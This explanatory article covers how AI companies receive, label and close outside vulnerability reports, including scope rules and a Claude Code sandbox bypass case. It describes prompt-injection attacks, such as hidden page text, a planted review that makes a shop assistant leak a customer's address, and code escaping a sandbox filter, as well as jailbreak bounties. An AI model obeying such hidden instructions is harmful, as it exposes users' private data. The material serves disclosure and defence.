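# How AI companies handle vulnerabilities reported by outsiders: duplicates, informative closures, fixes and accepted risk

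## How an outside report is received, sorted and closed

AI companies learn of some security flaws from outsiders. For example, an independent researcher might notice that a coding assistant runs a command without asking the user, and report this privately to the company. The company's staff then check whether the researcher is right and whether they already knew about the flaw, and decide whether to change anything. They close the report with a label such as Resolved, Duplicate or Informative.

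The labels come from ordinary software security, where companies use them to manage the queue of reports and decide who gets credit. Someone who wants to know whether a product is safe has other questions: whether the flaw is real, whether this reporter was first, whether the company has fixed the flaw, and whether it has told users. The answer to one is usually a poor guide to the others, and it is easy to confuse them, for instance by taking "we knew about that" to mean "we have dealt with that".

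### Programmes, advisories and prompt injection

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) is the practice of reporting a flaw privately to its owner and agreeing when to make it public. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that mediates between researchers and companies, describes the aim in *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* as reducing the attacker's advantage while the owner works on the problem. It defines a vulnerability as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate "an explicit or implicit security policy". Under this definition, a company and a researcher can agree on exactly what a product does and still disagree about whether it has a vulnerability, because that depends on the policy.

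A vulnerability disclosure programme is a company's published channel and rules for receiving reports of flaws, without payment. A bug bounty also takes reports but pays for valid ones. On 7 May 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, closed its unpaid programme to new reports and sent researchers to its bug bounty instead (Anthropic, 2026). That bounty runs on HackerOne and OpenAI's runs on Bugcrowd, both commercial platforms that handle reports for other firms. Google runs its bounty itself.

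A report may lead to two kinds of public record. A security advisory names a flaw, the affected versions and the remedy. A CVE identifier is a unique number for one vulnerability in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, so people discussing a flaw can be sure they mean the same one. Many real flaws never get a CVE identifier. OpenAI, for example, generally assigns them to flaws in software it distributes but usually not to flaws on its own servers.

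Many of the flaws peculiar to AI products involve prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text an AI system reads, so that the system acts on them. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page with a soup recipe, and the page's author has added a sentence in white letters on a white background, asking any AI system to finish by praising turnips. The assistant treats that sentence as an order and ends its summary with praise for turnips, and the user cannot see where it came from. This example is harmless, but an assistant that can also read email or run programs might follow a hidden order to pass on private data. In a jailbreak, by contrast, the user gets the model to break its own safety rules.

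A mitigation is a change that makes a flaw harder to exploit or less harmful without removing it. In the turnip page example, the company might make its assistant ask the user before sending any message. Hidden text could still steer the summary, but it could no longer make the assistant send a message without the user noticing.

### From submission to publication

CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides disclosure into discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment. Different people act at each stage, and a report can stop at almost any stage.

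The researcher must first find the right reporting channel, which can be hard. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts for *FLARE-AI*. They found that many AI researchers did not know about existing channels, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Even a researcher who knows which company to contact may pick the wrong program. In March 2026, OpenAI opened a second bounty program for abuse and safety risks that may not qualify as security vulnerabilities, and its teams move reports between the two programs (OpenAI, 2026). The forms are short. Longpre and colleagues counted four required fields on OpenAI's Bugcrowd form and five on Anthropic's.

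Anthropic asks researchers for one vulnerability per report, steps detailed enough for staff to repeat the attack, and a working proof of concept. It reserves the right to close theoretical reports from scanners or AI tools as Not Applicable. It promises to acknowledge a report within three business days. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), joint guidance from five security organisations in the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and Britain, suggests two to three.

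The report then goes to triage, where someone decides whether it is valid, new and serious. If the company pays a platform to do triage, the platform's staff read the report first. A HackerOne analyst explains in *The View from the Other Side* that the triage team filters out Informative, Duplicate and Not Applicable reports and passes the valid ones to the company. A researcher may therefore receive a closing label before anyone on the company's own security team has studied the report.

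The company's security team then checks the report again. The published *HackerOne Process* of GitLab, a software company outside the AI field, tells staff to "trust but verify" the platform's validation. They repeat the test, score the severity, open an internal ticket and notify the teams concerned, and only then set the report to Triaged. On HackerOne, Triaged means that the flaw is live and has been sent on for repair. Bugcrowd uses the same word for an earlier stage, when the platform's engineer has finished with the report but the company has not yet accepted it.

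Validation is also less clear-cut for an AI system than for most software, since a model may follow a hidden instruction on one run and ignore it on the next. OpenAI's safety bounty requires a prompt injection to work at least half the time, so an attack that succeeds on three tries out of ten would not qualify, even though it sometimes works.

Google's own security engineers triage each report, without an outside platform, and if they find something, they file a "product bug" with the team that owns the product. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), who had access to Google's internal data, write in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* that one report can produce several product bugs and that most reports produce none. Staff can later discover that two product bugs share a cause and merge them. Google's *Frequently asked questions* gives an intake of around 200 reports a week, while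 Wang and colleagues counted 957 distinct vulnerabilities in Google's main and cloud programmes across 2023 and 2024. The two figures may cover different programmes and periods, so they can't be used to calculate a reliable rate, but clearly only a small share of reports lead to a distinct vulnerability.

The product team's engineers, who own the code, write the change and fit it in among their other work. The security team can press for the change and track it. The change may be a full fix or a mitigation, and Anthropic promises researchers that it will "address, mitigate, or remediate" a confirmed flaw as far as is feasible. The joint guidance recommends showing the change to the researcher before release to check that it works. On HackerOne, a report is in the Retesting state when the company believes it has repaired the flaw and is waiting for the researcher to confirm.

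Publishing a report is a separate decision from closing it. Under the joint guidance, companies should publish an advisory that anyone can read without logging in, with the affected versions, severity, remedy and CVE identifier. They should also avoid silent fixes, which are security fixes not identified to users as such. Practice varies. Google's Chrome programme makes an issue public automatically 14 weeks after closing it as Fixed. In Google's general programme, the researcher has to request publication, and Google may decline. On HackerOne, a company can switch disclosure off, and HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards* apply that ban to every report, including those closed as Informative, Duplicate or Not Applicable.

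The last step is deployment, when someone installs the fix. If the program runs on a user's own computer, the user or an automatic updater installs it, and an advisory gives people a reason to update quickly. If a chatbot runs on the company's servers, the company installs the fix and the user doesn't have to do anything. Users of a hosted service can therefore be exposed to a flaw, or protected from one, without knowing it.

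### The closing labels

The table below lists the closing labels of the three programmes. The definitions come from HackerOne's *Report States*, Bugcrowd's *Assigning Submission Statuses* (written for companies) and *Understanding Substates* (written for researchers), and Google's list of statuses, which Wang and colleagues reproduce in an appendix. "Open" means that a researcher cannot tell from the label whether their report came first. "Implied" means that the definition does not mention which report came first, but a later report should normally have received a different label.

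| Programme and label | Meaning in the documentation | Real? | First? | Fixed? | Users told? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackerOne: Resolved | The flaw no longer reproduces; nobody needs to act | Yes | Implied | Yes, in the company's view | Open |
| HackerOne: Informative | Valid information that requires no action; often implies accepted risk | Partly: the facts may be right without counting as a vulnerability | Open | No action planned | Open |
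| HackerOne: Duplicate | Someone reported the issue earlier, or the company already knew; also for several reports that one fix settles | Open | No | Open | Open |
| HackerOne: Not Applicable | No valid, reproducible issue and no demonstrated security effect | No, in the company's view | Open | Open | Open |
| HackerOne: Spam | No legitimate vulnerability; perhaps abusive or an advertisement | No, in the company's view | Open | Open | Open |
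| Bugcrowd: Resolved | A valid flaw that the company has fixed | Yes | Implied | Yes, in the company's view | Open |
| Bugcrowd: Informational | The behaviour reproduces, but the company will not fix it | Yes, as behaviour | Open | No, though a mitigation may exist | Open |
| Bugcrowd: Duplicate | Matches a named earlier report or known issue, and takes over its status | Same as the original | No | Original report not yet marked Resolved | Open |
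| Bugcrowd: Out of Scope | Falls outside the programme's published terms | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Bugcrowd: Not Reproducible | Staff could not repeat the attack | Unconfirmed | Open | Open | Open |
| Bugcrowd: Not Applicable | Does not apply to this company's product | Not for this product | Open | Open | Open |
| Google: Fixed | A security engineer has verified the fix | Yes | Implied | Yes, in the company's view | Open; the report becomes eligible for publication |
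| Google: Won't fix | Intended behaviour, or accepted risk, or an issue that staff found first | Open | Open | Open; work may be under way | Open |
| Google: Duplicate | The same researcher or another outsider reported it earlier | Open | No, unless the earlier report was the researcher's own | Open | Open |

The last column shows that none of the three programmes has a label that means users know about the vulnerability. Even Resolved and Fixed, the most informative labels, mean only that it has been repaired.

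Google's "Won't fix" label is the one most likely to mislead, because it sounds like a refusal but can mean that a fix is under way. Google lists three grounds for it, so a report closed this way may describe no real flaw, a real flaw that Google has decided to accept, or a real flaw that staff had already found and are working to fix. Researchers need to read the explanation Google sends with each such closure to learn which applies. HackerOne would file the last case under "Duplicate", because its definition includes issues the company already knew about from any source, while Google uses "Duplicate" only when an outsider has already reported the issue.

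Bugcrowd once had a "Won't fix" label too. Bugcrowd's *The Informational Revolution* explains that the company had used it for reports that were technically true but did not apply in context, for flaws with a mitigation in place, and for accepted risk. Some customers disliked the suggestion that they were knowingly leaving something broken, so Bugcrowd renamed the label Informational and said it would treat it as an accepted outcome. Its page for companies lists Informational among the accepted statuses, but its page for researchers lists it among the rejected ones while marking it as valid. On both pages, the label means that the report is accurate and the company receiving it does not plan to change anything.

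HackerOne automatically closes a report as Informative if triage staff ask for more information and the report remains in the needs-more-information state for more than 30 days. When this happens, nobody has judged the flaw harmless or accepted the risk.

If it is uncertain whether an original report describes a genuine flaw, the same is true of its duplicates. HackerOne adjusts a researcher's reputation score for a duplicate according to whether the original is labelled Resolved, Informative or Not Applicable, which suggests that not every duplicate points to a genuine flaw. Researchers can infer slightly more from a duplicate label on Bugcrowd, where a company may not mark a report as a duplicate of one it has already resolved, because a flaw that still reproduces after a fix counts as new. The label therefore suggests that the company had not recorded a fix for the earlier report when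 it applied the label.

### One invented report

Suppose a researcher, Ines, tests a company's AI coding assistant. She finds that hidden text in a project file can make the assistant run a command without asking the user, and she reports this on 3 March. A triager successfully repeats her test on 5 March, then searches the company's records and finds a ticket that an employee opened about the same weakness on 10 February. The product team is already rebuilding the permission check and plans to release the new version on 20 April. The company has published nothing about the weakness.

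On 5 March the flaw is real and unfixed, users do not know about it, and Ines was not the first to report it. On HackerOne, the company closes her report as Duplicate. Google would close it as Won't fix because an employee filed the February ticket; if another outsider had filed that ticket, Google would close hers as Duplicate. On Bugcrowd, the company would also close it as Duplicate, but would have to provide evidence of the February ticket. Whichever label the report gets, anyone who runs the assistant on an untrusted project before 20 April is exposed to the flaw.

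In its bounty policy of May 2026, Anthropic said it was working on a broad repair for flaws that bypass the permission prompt shown before Claude Code, its coding agent, runs a command. The company still welcomed reports of such flaws, but warned that it would probably close them as duplicates if the coming repair would cover them. A researcher could therefore have a valid report closed while the flaw still worked. A careful reader of the public policy could learn that flaws of this type existed, but the policy did not list affected versions or offer users a remedy in the meantime, as an advisory would.

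## What AI companies accept as a vulnerability

Triage staff need a rule about which flaws count as vulnerabilities before they can sort a report. The rule is fairly settled for ordinary software. AI companies also have to decide what to do when a product's code runs as written but its model still does something it shouldn't.

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) examines how companies' written policies treat AI flaws and sets out the two main positions on such flaws. On the outcome view, a leak of private data is a vulnerability whatever caused it. On the special-case view, flaws in a model's behaviour differ in kind from flaws in code. Models are probabilistic (the same input can produce different results), and engineers can't fix them by correcting a faulty line of code.

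### One leak with two causes

Suppose an attacker wants the home address of Marta, a customer of an online shoe shop. The attacker types a fragment of a database command into the shop's search box. The shop's software passes it to the database as if the shop's programmers had written it, and the database returns Marta's address. This is a database injection, which security teams have dealt with for decades.

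Now suppose the search box is secure, but the shop has a chat assistant that can look up customers' details and send messages. The attacker carries out a prompt injection by posting a shoe review with an instruction to the assistant hidden in it. When Marta asks whether the shoes run small, the assistant reads the reviews, follows the hidden instruction and sends her address to the attacker.

If attacks are judged by their outcome, these two belong in the same category, because both give a stranger Marta's address. CERT/CC's definition also groups them together, since it depends on whether someone can violate a security policy, regardless of how.

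The first reason to treat the two flaws differently is that they are repaired differently. An engineer can fix the search box by changing the software so that the database handles typed text only as something to look for. When the engineer repeats the attack, it fails, and it will keep failing. The model has no equivalent line of code to change. Its developer can train it to ignore instructions in reviews, which might cut the attack's success rate from 60% to 5%, but a reworded review might raise the rate again. It isn't obvious when the shop could fairly close the report about the model as Resolved, or whether the reworded review would be a new flaw or a duplicate.

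Brown and Jaycox (2024) explain in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* that Google's staff sometimes can't reproduce a behaviour even from a well-written report with a clear video, because closely related models respond differently and a model's tuning changes over time. When an attack fails, staff can't tell whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the behaviour "just happens about once every hundred times".

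If an attack works 1% of the time and each attempt is independent, a tester who tries it 20 times has an 18% chance of seeing it work, and needs about 300 tries for a 95% chance. But if the assistant reads the review for 10,000 customers, the attacker gets about 100 of their addresses. The probabilistic argument therefore explains why some flaws are hard to confirm, even though those flaws can still do a lot of damage.

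The argument about patches is also weaker than it looks, at least for leaks, because the shop can change things other than the model. It could stop the assistant from sending messages to anyone except the customer it is serving. A hidden instruction might still mislead the assistant, but the assistant could no longer send Marta's address to the attacker that way. Whether the flaw has a discrete repair depends on how one describes it. Nobody has a complete repair for an assistant that obeys strangers, but the shop can stop it from sending them an address, although this would make the assistant less capable.

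In the first year that Google offered rewards for flaws in its generative AI products, it received over 140 reports, and about one in six led a product team to mitigate the flaw. Brown and Jaycox describe that as similar to the rate across Google's wider programme. The comparison is rough because Google had put jailbreaks out of scope from the start, and some of the reports may have concerned ordinary code. Still, the rate would probably be much lower if most flaws in AI products could not be fixed.

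Jailbreaks are harder to judge under the outcome view. If Marta talks the assistant into writing an obscene poem about shoes, no private data is exposed and nobody else is harmed. She has only broken the shop's rule about what its assistant may write. Piao and colleagues draw a comparison with spell-checkers, since nobody expects their makers to stop people from spelling abusive words correctly. That comparison works for the poem, but much less well for an answer that would help someone make a biological weapon, because the victims would be people outside the conversation.

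### What the written policies include

Piao and colleagues took their 264 AI vendors from product lists published by Gartner, a technology research firm. The lists cover model developers, coding assistants, data-science platforms and several other categories. For each vendor, they searched bounty platforms, standard security contact files and the web, finding 168 policy documents in total. They coded the passages about AI by hand, then compared them with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and with academic security research (the number of articles is given as 260 in the paper's abstract and 359 in its methods section).

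The study found no public reporting channel at 96 vendors (36%). Another 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% ran an unpaid disclosure programme, and the remaining 21 vendors offered only a contact address. Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI risks, including about half of the model developers.

The next table shows how often the policies put particular flaws in or out of scope. The percentages are based on the paper's table of counts. The paper's text gives slightly different rates for harmful output (42%) and hallucination (17%), which is when a model confidently produces false information.

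| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| System-level flaws, such as unauthorised access to data | 29 | 3 | 91% |
| Model extraction (copying a model by questioning it) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

These numbers are small enough that one more exclusion among the 14 mentions of prompt injection would have made the rate 64%. The broad pattern is more reliable than any single percentage, and it supports the outcome view. Vendors were most willing to accept a flaw when they described it by the security rule it broke. None of the 17 mentions of data access or authorisation was an exclusion.

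Eight vendors justified exclusions by citing a lack of demonstrable impact, and seven said that the "attack" was expected model behaviour. Five objected that the behaviour could not be reproduced reliably. Four cited low risk, including the code-hosting company GitHub, which accepts it "as a security/usability trade-off". The least common reason, given by only two vendors, including OpenAI, was that they could not patch the flaw, although this argument gets the most attention in the theoretical debate. A security team might give the two most common reasons for rejecting a report about a web form as well.

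Piao and colleagues suggest that most vendors appear to hold the outcome view, because 82% have no policy specific to AI. This overstates the evidence, because the 82% includes the 96 vendors with no reporting channel at all, and a company that takes no reports of any kind has not taken a position on prompt injection.

When a company has a reporting channel but its policy omits AI vulnerabilities, the omission is hard to interpret. The policy of Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, did not mention them, yet the company had patched a flaw in which a prompt injection let an attacker run code through its agent. A company may also list prompt injection as in scope and then reject most of the reports it gets. The study could not measure such rejections, see into the ten private programmes whose scope only invited researchers can read, or observe what companies find and fix through their own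 testing.

Discrimination, toxicity and misinformation made up 41% of the public incidents, but only 5% of vendors had policies that accepted reports of such problems as vulnerabilities. The real gap may be smaller, because the AI Incident Database relies heavily on press coverage, and journalists are more likely to report a chatbot's offensive remark than a quietly repaired flaw. Piao and colleagues recommend separate channels and monitoring for these problems, and do not argue that vendors should add them to their bounties.

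### Finding the right channel

Separate channels help only if people can find the right one. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems, including public incident databases and government bodies, and found large differences in what each would accept. The bounty programmes of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI accepted vulnerabilities, while a separate OpenAI form accepted safety incidents. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor accepted vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents. At OpenAI, more than one channel could cover the same problem.

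The 49 experts consulted between June and August 2025 came from 32 organisations, including AI developers, bounty platforms and universities. Researchers wanted short forms, while the people who receive reports wanted enough detail to act on. Developers in particular needed to know the model, its version and whether the user had reached it through a website, an API or another company's product. Most of the forms had a field only for the model's name or left the other details to a free-text box.

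Longpre and colleagues responded by building FLARE-AI, an open-source form that accepts every kind of flaw. Its first questions are whether harm has already occurred, whether someone with bad intentions could use the flaw, and whether child sexual abuse material is involved. The form chooses further questions based on the first two answers, and anyone who answers yes to the third is directed to the proper authorities instead. A researcher can then send one report to several companies and databases. Researchers don't have to guess a company's definition of a vulnerability before writing a report, although each company still applies its own rules to the reports it receives. The experts came mainly from North America and Europe, so the survey is a weaker guide to practice elsewhere.

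### The rules at four large companies

The study of 264 vendors covers policy changes up to August 2025. All four companies below have since published new rules or programmes. The table gives the date of each document because older versions are still easy to find.

| Company | Documents | Prompt injection that harms another user | Jailbreaks | Where jailbreaks go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security bounty, July 2024 version; safety bounty, 25 March 2026 | In scope of the safety bounty if it works at least half the time | Out of scope of both | A feedback form; occasional private bounties |
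| Anthropic | Bug bounty, 7 May 2026 | Not named; flaws in code and infrastructure are in scope | Out of scope | An email address; a separate bounty by application |
| Google | AI bounty, October 2025 | In scope for listed effects, such as changing the victim's account | Out of scope | Feedback tools inside each product |
| Microsoft | Copilot bounty, as of May 2026; severity classification, as of June 2026 | In scope; severity depends on the effect | No award if only the attacker is affected, or for content issues | Microsoft's security reporting portal |

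Microsoft comes closest to the outcome view. Its classification rates a prompt injection as Critical if the attacker can take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. If the user has to click something first, the rating drops to Important. Microsoft doesn't count extracting a system prompt (the standing instructions a service gives its model) as a vulnerability.

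The bounty for Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, covers less than the classification does. Microsoft excludes types of vulnerability for which it is already investigating broad mitigations, much as Anthropic expects to close many reports about its permission prompt as duplicates. A report of a real, serious and unfixed prompt injection could therefore earn nothing.

In December 2025 Microsoft made all its online services eligible for bounties from the day they launch, a policy it called "in scope by default", as SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft broadens bug bounty scope to include any vulnerability affecting its services* (2025) explains. The change covered more products, but not every kind of misbehaviour counted as a vulnerability, and the Copilot terms of May 2026 still excluded content issues.

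Press accounts conflict on whether Google's bounty rules cover prompt injection. When Google opened its dedicated AI bounty in October 2025, SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* described prompt injections as out of scope. *Google*, an article from the German technology site heise, lists prompt injections as qualifying flaws if the victim cannot see them and they change the victim's account. Longpre and colleagues found that Google defines four categories of prompt attack and accepts three, sending content violations elsewhere. SecurityWeek also lists several effects that a prompt injection could produce, such as leaking sensitive information or altering a victim's data, and gives $20,000 as the top reward for altering data. Most likely, Google excludes prompt injections that only change what the model writes and accepts those with one of the listed effects.

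OpenAI's position has changed. The July 2024 terms of its security bounty treated model safety issues as a special case because they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Content problems were out of scope unless they also had a security impact that staff could verify directly. The safety bounty of March 2026 accepts prompt injections that take over a victim's agent and make it leak data or act harmfully. It also covers agents that perform forbidden actions on OpenAI's own website at scale. OpenAI may still pay for flaws outside its list if there is a direct path to user harm and "discrete remediation steps" exist. It therefore still considers whether an unlisted flaw can be fixed, but its published criteria for listed prompt injections do not include that requirement.

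Requiring an injection to work at least half the time makes sense for the staff who have to confirm it, but that threshold is a poor measure of danger. The shoe-shop attack worked only once in a hundred attempts and still exposed the addresses of about 100 customers.

Anthropic's policy covers "infrastructure and code" but excludes the model's content and responses. The policy doesn't mention prompt injection, which can involve both. If hidden text makes Claude Code run a command, the cause is a model response and the effect is a program running on someone's computer. Anthropic invites reports of ways around the permission prompt, which suggests that it judges at least those cases by their effect.

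Anthropic also holds users responsible for some risks. In one mode, for example, the user lets Claude Code edit any file in the working folder without asking, and other software on the computer may then run an edited file. Anthropic does not consider this a vulnerability. If a report leads the company to describe a security risk in its documentation, it may pay $100, though the product itself may not change.

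### Separate routes for jailbreaks

All four companies want to hear about at least some harmful outputs, even where their main bounties exclude them. Brown and Jaycox gave three reasons why Google excludes jailbreaks. First, a jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, so its impact is hard to assess. Second, duplicate jailbreaks are hard to identify, which matters if only the first reporter gets paid. Third, any model may have infinitely many jailbreaks, so fixing them all may be infeasible. Brown and Jaycox also said that jailbreaks do real harm and that researchers kept asking Google to include them.

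Anthropic avoids some of these problems by paying for a much narrower kind of finding. In its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, as of May 2026, accepted applicants look for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that work across a wide range of requests. The models they test are protected by Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's system of safety filters. Anthropic gives participants a fixed set of harmful questions about biology and grades how detailed and accurate the answers are. It pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak. The fixed questions make impact easier to judge, and requiring universality rules out the endless small variations. The third problem remains, because finding one universal jailbreak does not show that there are no others.

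A company can pay a bounty for a jailbreak if it defines the harm and the test in advance. But this method covers only the harms that someone has chosen to test for, so a researcher with a jailbreak about fraud, for example, would have to use the ordinary email address. Anthropic's policies differ on which address that is. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, directs jailbreaks to the user safety team, while its bounty policy of May 2026 gives an address for model bugs.

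OpenAI also runs private bounties for particular harms, such as biological risks in ChatGPT Agent. For everything else, the companies prefer channels that reach the people who train the models. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, explain that Google's in-product feedback captures the model version and the user's context, which its safety teams need to diagnose problems and retrain models. This argument is reasonable, given what developers told Longpre and colleagues about missing details. However, Piao and colleagues found that companies which sent AI issues to a channel outside their disclosure programme paid researchers nothing for them.

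When deciding which harmful outputs deserve attention, several companies consider how much the model adds to what people can already find or do. Google (2023) excluded harmful uses that other tools already made possible, including answers that anyone could find online. OpenAI's safety bounty excludes information that is easy to find with a search engine. Microsoft considers how available the information is and how deep the model's answer goes, then classes a content issue as in or out of scope for investigation, without rating its severity.

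A company can also narrow its scope because it has too many reports to read. In October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source programme after invalid, AI-generated submissions overwhelmed its reviewers (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). This programme was separate from the AI bounty. The freeze also shuts out accurate reports of product vulnerabilities.

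## Reports closed as duplicates

A report is a duplicate if the company already had a record of the same flaw when the report arrived. Staff have to check that the record is older, which is usually easy, and that it concerns the same flaw, which can be hard. Intigriti, a European bounty platform, suggests asking whether the fix for the earlier report would also have fixed the later one.

The older record may be another outsider's report, in which case someone outside the company knows about the flaw and the platform has normally dated the report. Or the company's own staff may have found the flaw, perhaps recording it only in a private ticket. Or the company may have long known about the flaw and postponed the repair or decided against it. An internal finding also becomes a known issue if the company leaves it unfixed for long enough. According to HackerOne, if a company has listed a known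 issue on its programme page, it may close new reports of it as Informative rather than as duplicates.

### Why companies use the label

Paying only the first person to report a flaw avoids the problems of two alternatives. If a programme paid $500 for every accurate report, a researcher could have nine friends report the same flaw, and the company would pay $5,000 to learn one thing. If it instead split $500 among everyone who reported the flaw before the fix, the friends would gain nothing as a group, but an honest researcher would lose half the reward if one stranger also reported it, and nobody would know their share until the flaw was fixed. The drawback of paying only the first reporter is that a researcher can do a week of good work and earn nothing. Google's *Duplicates* acknowledges how frustrating this is and mentions a case in which two reports of one bug arrived seconds apart.

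The label also keeps engineers from fixing the same flaw twice. Ten reports of one flaw should lead to one ticket, though all ten are worth counting. Intigriti's *Preventing the growing costs of repeat and duplicate bug bounty submissions* recommends treating repeat reports as a possible reason to raise a flaw's priority. It also describes an "accepted duplicate", which gives the later reporter credit for a valid finding.

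Usually only the company can check whether a report duplicates an earlier one, because it holds the records. HackerOne's *Duplicate Reports* says companies can choose whether to add the later researcher to the original report, where that person can read its contents and comments. Cantina's *My finding was marked Duplicate and I disagree* says Cantina never shows researchers the original. Researchers can appeal with proof of a different root cause or attack path, but they have to do so without having read the original report.

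The company also has a financial interest in closing a report as a duplicate, since it usually pays nothing for duplicates. This isn't evidence that companies cheat, but a researcher can't tell from the label whether a closure was honest.

A researcher also can't tell whether the company has fixed anything. Ines's report matched a ticket that was three weeks old, and the fix was still seven weeks away. Real delays can be longer. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) studied security reports about Firefox and Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome. Flaws in the versions that ordinary people use took an average of 81 days to fix in Chromium and 74 in Firefox, counting from the first report. Many fixes came much faster, but a report that duplicated one from the previous week could easily have described an attack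 that would keep working for another two months.

### The Claude Code sandbox report of April 2026

Claude Code can run commands inside a sandbox that limits what they can reach. The sandbox's network filter is meant to allow connections only to hosts the user has approved. Aonan Guan, who leads cloud and AI security at the smart-home company Wyze Labs, found that the filter and the operating system could interpret the same host name differently, so the filter could approve a connection that went to an attacker's address.

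The flaw mattered most when combined with a prompt injection. Hidden instructions could run hostile code inside the sandbox, and that code could then send out passwords or source code that the filter should have blocked. The flaw affected people who had approved addresses with a wildcard, an entry that covers every address under a domain.

Guan reported this through HackerOne, and Anthropic closed the report as a duplicate. The table uses statements from Guan and Anthropic reported in *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* (SecurityWeek) and *Even Claude agrees* (Lyons, 2026). The release date of version 2.1.90 comes from Anthropic's changelog.

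| Date | Event | Whose account |
|---|---|---|
| 20 October 2025 | The sandbox becomes generally available with the flaw in it | Guan |
| 27 March 2026 | Anthropic commits a fix to the public repository of sandbox-runtime, the library behind the sandbox | Anthropic |
| 31 March 2026 | Claude Code 2.1.88 ships with the fix | Anthropic |
| 1 April 2026 | Claude Code 2.1.90 comes out, the first version that Guan counts as fixed | Guan |
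| 3 April 2026 | Guan submits the report | Both |
| 20 May 2026 | Guan publishes the research | Guan |

Even if Guan is right about the version, a fixed release was out two days before the report. The accounts differ by only about a day on when users could get the fix, and Guan told Lyons that the timeline was not in dispute.

The difference may be due to Anthropic's withdrawal of version 2.1.88. That release accidentally exposed Claude Code's source code, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) reports, and Anthropic soon removed it from the public package registry, according to *Inside Claude Code*. The changelog skips from 2.1.87 to 2.1.89. Many users probably never installed 2.1.88, so their first fixed version would have been a later one. This wouldn't explain why Guan names 2.1.90 rather than 2.1.89, which has the same date.

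Anthropic's account gives good reason to call the report a duplicate. HackerOne's definition covers anything the company's team already knew, and Anthropic points to a public commit made a week before the report. The commit can't show when staff found the flaw or how they learned of it, so Anthropic's statement is the only support for the description "internal finding". The duplicate label also hides a large difference between this case and Ines's. Guan's attack had already stopped working on the current version, while Ines's still worked when the company closed her report.

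Guan objects that Anthropic didn't notify users of the fix. The changelog entries for 2.1.89 and 2.1.90 don't mention a fix to the network filter, though Anthropic does describe some security fixes there, including one on 9 April for a permission bypass that could have let an attacker run arbitrary code. Anthropic's spokesperson told Lyons that "anyone can view" the sandbox commit. That is true, but a user would have had to know that Claude Code depended on sandbox-runtime, follow its code changes and recognise this one as a security fix. Without notice, someone who had relied on the filter since October would have had no reason to check old connection logs or replace passwords.

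Both sides agree that the flaw was real, that Guan was not the first to find it and that Anthropic has fixed it. They disagree about whether a public code change was enough to inform users. Guan has the better argument, because the people at risk were Claude Code users, few of whom would read the library's commits.

No advisory for this flaw in the library had appeared by 13 July 2026. GitLab's public list for sandbox-runtime then contained only *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing*, which concerns an earlier flaw, CVE-2025-66479. ThaiCERT, Thailand's national computer emergency team, had issued a warning, *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions* (2026), the day after Guan published.

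Anthropic has published advisories for other vulnerabilities in Claude Code's sandbox. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026) records one from February, and its *CVE-2026-55607* (2026) records another from July, with the affected versions and a credit to an outside researcher. A handful of cases can't show whether accepted outside reports lead to advisories more often than internal findings do. If they do, whether users hear about a flaw would depend partly on who found it first.

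### When two flaws are the same

Under Intigriti's test, the two network-filter flaws were similar but not duplicates. Both let data leave a sandbox that should have contained it, but they had different causes. In the earlier one, the software treated a setting that meant "allow nothing" as "allow everything". Anthropic fixed that in November 2025, but the fix did not remove the host-name flaw.

The platforms broadly agree on this approach. Bugcrowd's *Introduction to Bug Bounty Duplicates* says that if an application has ten database injections and each needs its own code change, the company should pay for all ten, even though they are the same type of flaw. HackerOne offers companies an automated tool that looks for likely duplicates by comparing root cause and attack path as well as the type of flaw, so it can match two reports that are worded quite differently. The tool's documentation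 warns that if a flaw comes back after the company has resolved it, the new report may describe a regression, where a later change has undone the fix, rather than a duplicate.

The location of a flaw is a poor guide to whether two reports are duplicates. David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, tested whether AI models could find six known flaws in widely used software. Two of the six were in the same file of FFmpeg, a program for handling video. In one, the code miscounted the space left in a table, and in the other it could go on using memory that it had already released. When a model looking for the memory flaw found the counting flaw, David and Gervais recorded a real discovery but not a match. In the FreeBSD operating system, two files contained copies of one mistake, and they treated these as a single target, although a bounty programme that pays for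 each code change might have paid twice.

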